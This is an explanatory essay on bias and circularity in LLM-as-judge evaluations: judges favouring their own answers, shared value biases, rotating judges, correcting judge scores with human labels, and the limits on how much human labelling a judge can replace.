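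In practice, the advantages can be very unequal. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) includes a table of this kind, with judges in place of reference writers. Five models answered the MT-Bench questions and graded one another's answers from 1 to 10. GPT-5.2 scored itself 8.67 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 7.91, a lead of 0.76 for GPT-5.2. Claude scored itself 8.52 and GPT-5.2 at 8.49, a lead of 0.03 for Claude. If their advantages were equal, GPT-5.2's real lead would be (0.76 − 0.03)/2, or about 0.37. But the other three judges put its lead at 0.09, −0.05 and −0.25, an average of −0.07. Measured against that average, GPT-5.2 favoured itself by 0.83 points and Claude didn't favour itself.

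An evaluator should therefore add a third writer unrelated to both candidates. In the invented example, if A led by 4 points under the third writer's references, A's advantage from using its own references would be 4 points and B's would be 6.

A model can do worse on its own material. In *BenchBench* (2026), models wrote test questions, and most model families were slightly more accurate on questions from their own family. Claude and Qwen3 were less accurate on theirs, possibly because they wrote harder questions. Comparing all candidates on the same questions keeps difficulty from being mistaken for an effect of self-authorship, because difficulty counts as part of the writer's leniency and cancels out.

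Models that write references also gain an advantage when they are scored against them. *Khmer PFGen-Bench* (Loem, Imajo and colleagues, 2026) scored answers to 50 questions in Khmer, the language of Cambodia, against 18,274 references from nine models. The score depends partly on how many of the references contain the same short runs of characters as the answer. A model's own references raised its score, so the leaderboard leaves them out when it scores that model. It keeps references from related models, which could still raise the score. Model rankings changed little between different sets of references, with correlations of at least 0.95. The advantage would probably matter more if one model wrote all the references, since each model wrote only a fraction of these.

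A second writer's references could also test the claim in *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* that mistakes in the references affect all models equally. If the claim is right, switching to the second set of references shouldn't change the gaps between candidates' scores.

### Larger tables, and judges that can't tell answers apart

With more than two models, evaluators can subtract each candidate's and each writer's average, much as Żatuchin did for product descriptions. What remains in each cell is the residual:

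residual(c, w) = score(c, w) − average for c − average for w + overall average

*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) did this for eleven models that answered questions about images and then graded one another's conversations. All eleven had a positive residual for their own conversations, with a mean of 2.6 points. This slightly understates the bias because the averages include each model's own grade. If all n models give themselves the same advantage d, the residual is d × (1 − 1/n), so 2.6 points corresponds to an advantage of about 2.9.

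The weakest model in that study, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, had by far the largest residual, 12.9 points, but this may not be favouritism. A judge that gives every candidate the same score will appear to favour the weakest one, because the other judges mark that candidate down. If the judge is itself the weakest candidate, this looks like self-preference. Qwen 2.5 7B is a likely case in the table by Zhu and colleagues. It gave all five models between 7.87 and 8.02, and it tied for first place under its own judgement but came last under the other judges'.

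A residual can also reflect a real disagreement about quality. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test of scientific agents, GPT-5.6 Sol was the only one of three judges to rank itself first. It scored Claude Opus 5 at 6.40, while the other two judges scored Opus at 8.15 and 8.29. It also ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same family, second of nine models, while the others ranked Luna fourth. The researchers could not tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol favoured its family or detected a real difference in quality that the other judges missed, so they called Luna's pooled ranking the least trustworthy number in the study.

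### A taste that every writer shares

Suppose A and B both write references that recommend reporting falsified safety records to a manager. As a candidate, B often adds that the worker can go to the regulator, and it loses 3 points for this under both sets of references. The crossed design will still give A a 3-point lead, although the two models may be equally good or B may be better. Because the loss is the same under every writer, the equation counts it as part of quality(B), and adding a third writer whose references make the same recommendation would not correct this.

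Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove a similar result for judges that compare answers in pairs. Let θ be an answer's quality, x a feature such as elaborate wording, and b the judge's bonus for that feature. The judge's choices depend only on the total, θ + bx. Raising every θ by δx and lowering b by δ leaves the total unchanged:

(θ + δx) + (b − δ)x = θ + bx

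Collecting more comparisons cannot show how much of the total is quality and how much is the bonus for the feature. Some evaluators fit a statistical model to estimate the bonus and subtract it, but the split comes from an assumption built into the model, usually that quality is unrelated to the feature.

One way to measure a judge's style bias is to show it the same content in two versions, one plain and one elaborate. Any preference between them must come from the wording. In these pairs, GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborate version every time, while the strongest judges showed no such bias. This method works for style but not for values, because an answer that mentions the regulator gives different advice from one that doesn't.

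The other solution is to use a small set of answers whose quality people have already established. The evaluator applies the correction only if it improves agreement with those answers. With at least ten such answers, no harmful correction passed this check in 6,000 simulated decisions.

### Using human ratings to separate quality from bias

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use human ratings to estimate how much a judge favours its own answers and those of its relatives. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and all nine then graded every answer on six qualities, such as completeness and factual correctness. Three trained people also rated each answer. The researchers fitted this regression, shown here without a constant and an adjustment for each quality:

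judge's score = δⱼ + βⱼ × human score + γⱼ × [own answer] + λ × [relative's answer] + error

Each judge j has its own leniency δⱼ and slope βⱼ, which measures how closely its scores follow the human ones. A judge that can't tell answers apart gets a slope near zero instead of an apparent bias. The self-bias γⱼ is how much higher the judge scores its own answer than an unrelated model's answer that people rated equally. The family bias λ is the corresponding difference for answers by models related to the judge.

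In the researchers' example, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If people score two answers 0.5 each, the judge scores the other model's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65.

The real estimates were much smaller. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Spiliopoulou and colleagues put the self-bias at roughly 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is small, but most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0, and the bias was about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

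An effect this small could partly come from noise in the human ratings. All three raters gave the same rating 81% of the time, but their agreement was low after correcting for chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28, where 1 is perfect). Noisy ratings lower the estimated slope, so the regression counts some of a real difference in quality as self-bias. Suppose the true slope is 0.8, noise lowers the estimate to 0.4, and the judge's own answers really are better by 0.05. The regression would then give a self-bias of (0.8 − 0.4) × 0.05 = 0.02 even if the judge had none.

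That error would make strong models look biased towards themselves and weak ones biased against themselves, which resembles the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B. It doesn't explain the result for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is much weaker than GPT-4o. The pattern also held when the researchers replaced the human scores with scores from model judges of another family. This reduces the concern about noisy raters but can't rule out preferences shared across model families.

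The regression also assumes that, apart from self-bias, judges and people score answers the same way. If a judge favors long answers more than people do and its own answers are short, the lower scores it gives short answers can hide its self-bias. The researchers also left out harmful and very subjective requests, where differences in values would matter most. An evaluator could run the same regression on scores against references, with the reference-writing model in place of the judge, but would need human ratings of answers to those excluded requests.

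### Rotating the judges

Zhu and colleagues propose CyclicJudge, a cheaper way to limit the influence of any one judge. It assigns the members of a fixed panel in turn, so that each grades the same number of answers. If one judge is 0.6 points more lenient than the panel average and another is 0.6 points stricter, their offsets cancel.

The method rests on splitting the variation in a candidate's scores. Let σ²ₐ be the variance between several answers to the same prompt, σ²ⱼ the variance between judges' offsets, and σ²ₑ the remaining noise. With n prompts, B grades per prompt and a panel of K judges, the variance of the final score, apart from the choice of prompts, is:

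All judges grade each answer: (K σ²ₐ + σ²ₑ) / nB

A random judge grades each answer: (σ²ₐ + σ²ⱼ + σ²ₑ) / nB

Judges rotate: (σ²ₐ + σ²ₑ) / nB

Rotating the judges removes their offsets without requiring several grades per answer. If a single judge grades everything, σ²ⱼ is not divided by anything, so adding prompts and answers doesn't reduce it.

To test this, the researchers drew many samples from their full table of grades and checked how often the top model in a sample differed from the full panel's choice.

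| Who grades | Wrong top model, 5 grades per prompt | Wrong top model, 50 grades per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51% | about 50% |
| A random judge for each answer | 33% | 6.7% |
| All five judges for each answer | 27% | 2.5% |
| Judges in rotation | 20% | 0.2% |

On a second benchmark, about mental-health support, a single judge picked the wrong top model 20% of the time, and all three ways of using several judges picked the right one every time.

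"Wrong" here only means different from the panel's average. As Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, any bias the whole panel shares is part of that average, so rotation reproduces it. Extra judges help less than independent ones would because they make many of the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates an average correlation of 0.391 between judges' errors, which makes k judges equivalent to about k / (1 + 0.391 × (k − 1)) independent ones. Nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and a panel of any size would stay below 2.6.

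Rotation also leaves in part of the bonus each candidate gives itself. On MT-Bench, the panel puts GPT-5.2 ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.10 points, but this includes GPT-5.2's generous grade for itself. The three judges unrelated to either model put GPT-5.2 behind by 0.07 points.

*CoEval* (2026) instead drops every judge from the candidate's own family, which changed no rankings in its tests and moved scores by at most 0.016. But dropping judges can make the comparison unfair, because different candidates then have different judges. If we drop each model's grade of itself from the table by Zhu and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash falls from first place to third. Most of that fall comes from Gemini being the most lenient judge on the panel, rather than from self-preference. Every other candidate keeps Gemini's high grades, and only Gemini loses them. An evaluator who drops judges should first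 subtract each judge's average from its grades, or compare two candidates using only judges unrelated to both.

The same rotation could work for reference writers, with each writer supplying references for an equal share of the prompts. This requires no more references than using one writer, but it has the same limits as averaging over several writers.

### Correcting a score with human labels

People can rate a sample of the answers to measure the judge's error directly. The evaluator then subtracts the average error from the judge's score on the full set. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference:

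estimate = average judge score on all answers + average of (human − judge) on the labelled sample

Suppose a judge passes 70% of a candidate's answers. On a random sample, people pass 60% and the judge passes 68%. The estimate is:

0.70 + (0.60 − 0.68) = 0.62

The judge scored the sample 8 points too high, so the evaluator subtracts 8 points from the judge's score on the full set. This is the same as calculating 0.60 + (0.70 − 0.68). The human score on the sample was 0.60, but the judge's scores suggest the sample was slightly harder than the full set, so the estimate goes up by 2 points.

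The correction works because the judge's average error cancels. If the sample is random, the judge's expected score on it equals its expected score on the full set:

expected estimate = E[judge] + E[human] − E[judge] = E[human]

This holds for samples of any size, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves. On average, the correction removes error from any source, including a model's relation to the reference writer, a preference for long answers and a preference shared by all models. It also works for a metric such as BLEU, once its scores are on the same scale as the human ratings.

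With N judge scores and a separate sample of n human labels, the variance is:

variance = Var(judge) / N + Var(human − judge) / n

Judge scores are cheap, so N can be large and the first term small. The second depends on how much the judge's error varies from answer to answer. A judge that is always exactly 8 points too generous needs very few labels, while one that is erratic needs many. If the judge is erratic enough, the correction adds more noise than it removes. Evaluators can avoid this by giving the judge a weight between 0 and 1:

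estimate = 0.60 + weight × (0.70 − 0.68)

A weight of 0 leaves out the judge's scores, and a weight of 1 applies the full correction. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's scores follow the human labels.

### Why the sample must be random and cover each candidate

The judge's error on answers that look suspicious may be quite different from its error overall, so people shouldn't label only those answers. Suppose the judge scores answers to routine requests 2 points too high and answers to value conflicts 20 points too high. A sample of mostly value conflicts would lead the evaluator to subtract far too much from the overall score. The evaluator can still sample some kinds of answers more heavily, provided they know each answer's chance of selection and weight for it. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) recommends collecting more human ratings for the kinds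 of answers on which the judge predicts those ratings poorly.

Each candidate also needs its own sample. Suppose the judge overrates A by 12 points because A is related to it, and overrates B by 4. A pooled sample gives an average error of 8, so the evaluator subtracts 8 from both scores, and the gap between A and B is still 8 points too large. Pooling makes the absolute scores look better calibrated but doesn't remove the circularity.

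Other shared corrections can make the comparison worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studies one that uses the judge's error rates. If the judge passes a share q₁ of good answers and fails a share q₀ of bad ones:

estimate = (judge's pass rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The denominator is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a small denominator magnifies any difference in how well the judge handles the two candidates.

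Fiedler tested this on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B by 4.8 points. With Mistral Large as the judge, the results were:

| Method | Gemma's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | – |
| Judge's raw scores | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| One set of error rates for both models | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Prediction-powered, separate for each model | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |

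The shared correction made a wrong result much worse, with an interval that excludes zero. Separate corrections got the direction right but made the lead too large. The judge was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers, and in such cases Fiedler advises weakening the conclusion instead of looking for a better formula.

A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also scored Gemma 3 lower, by 11.5 points, although the two models are related. Their relation is a reason to check for bias, but we can't infer the direction of any error from it.

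### How much labelling a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed to evaluate a candidate that is at least as good as the judge. The result covers pass-or-fail scores, including safety tests and pairwise wins.

They start from ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. For any unbiased method that labels a random sample, n human labels plus unlimited judge scores are worth at most this many labels:

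n / (1 − ρ²)

They then show that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with people on at least 50% of answers but no more often than the candidate succeeds, so the limit is 2n.

A high agreement rate is poor evidence that a judge is useful. Suppose people would pass 90 of a candidate's 100 answers, and the judge agrees with them on 90. In the best case, the judge fails all 10 bad answers and 10 good ones. Half of its failing verdicts are then wrong, ρ² is 0.44, and 100 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts give as precise an estimate as 180 human labels alone. A judge that passes everything also agrees with people on 90 answers, but it saves no labelling.

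The limit is strict for safety tests, where good candidates rarely fail. If a candidate's answers are safe 98% of the time, the judge must agree with people on more than 98% of them before a larger saving is possible.

In practice, the savings were usually below the limit. On multiple-choice questions, only the best models of the time, when judging the much weaker Llama 2 7B, saved more than half the labels. GPT-4 never saved that many on MT-Bench. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of verdicts helped a little, but the standard correction still has the same limit. Dorner and colleagues also cite a 2018 study that applied an equivalent method to older automatic metrics and gained only about 10% in efficiency.

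The limit doesn't apply when grading is much easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the candidate, the maximum rises from twice the labels to four times. Grading could be that much easier when the judge only checks whether a model refused, but probably not when it decides whether the refusal was right.

The proof also assumes that evaluators choose the labelled answers at random, so later work has tried to reduce the number of human labels needed by choosing the sample differently. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) sorts the answers into ten groups by judge score. People label a random sample from each group in proportion to its size, and the evaluator averages their labels, weighting each group by its size. The judge affects only which answers people label, so its bias can't enter the estimate.

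Once they had sampled this way, adding the best fixed correction reduced the squared error by only another 1.0% to 5.3% in the main tests, because the sampling had already used most of the information in the judge's scores. A more elaborate method, which sends people the answers with uncertain judge scores, beat its own random-sampling control for 18 of 19 question-answering systems but beat the simple grouped sample for only four. The study doesn't overturn the limit, because Dorner and colleagues had also tried grouped sampling and found that for the best models a judge's correction rarely more than doubled the value of the labels.

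Liu and colleagues add that a smaller error for each system doesn't always make the evaluator more likely to pick the best one. An evaluator who wants a ranking should therefore test how often a given number of labels produces the correct ranking.

### What to report

A reader can judge how circular an evaluation is if its authors report the following:

- Who wrote the references, including the model version, and whether people checked or edited them.
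- Which model judged, with its prompt, or which metric produced the scores.
- How the writer and the judge are related to each candidate, through a shared family or through training data.
- Every candidate's score under a second writer from another family, with an interval for each gap between candidates.
- The judge's or metric's agreement with people for each candidate separately, along with the number of labels, how the evaluators chose them and any correction they applied.
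- Agreement with people among the top systems alone, since weak systems inflate the overall figure.
- The date of the human labels, because a judge validated on older systems may not suit new ones.
- Who the human raters were and whom they represent.

The Khmer benchmark shows why agreement with human judgment needs to be reported separately for the top systems. Its scores ranked models almost as a native speaker did (ρ = 0.94), but when Loem and colleagues compared the best models' answers to the same question, agreement with the speaker was close to chance.

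The last item matters because people disagree about values, and a correction moves the score towards the views of whoever did the labelling. In the earlier example, people passed 60% of the sampled answers. That could average 75% from one group of raters and 45% from another, who think the model should refuse more often. The corrected score of 0.62 would then reflect an even mix of the two groups, and with a different mix, another candidate could rank first.

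More labels from the same people won't settle that. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) treats the spread of human labels as the target to match, rather than as noise around one true answer. For an alignment evaluation, this means naming the population, such as adult users in a particular country or one company's compliance officers, before collecting labels. If groups within that population disagree, the evaluator can report a corrected score for each group, but this requires a separate sample of labels from each.
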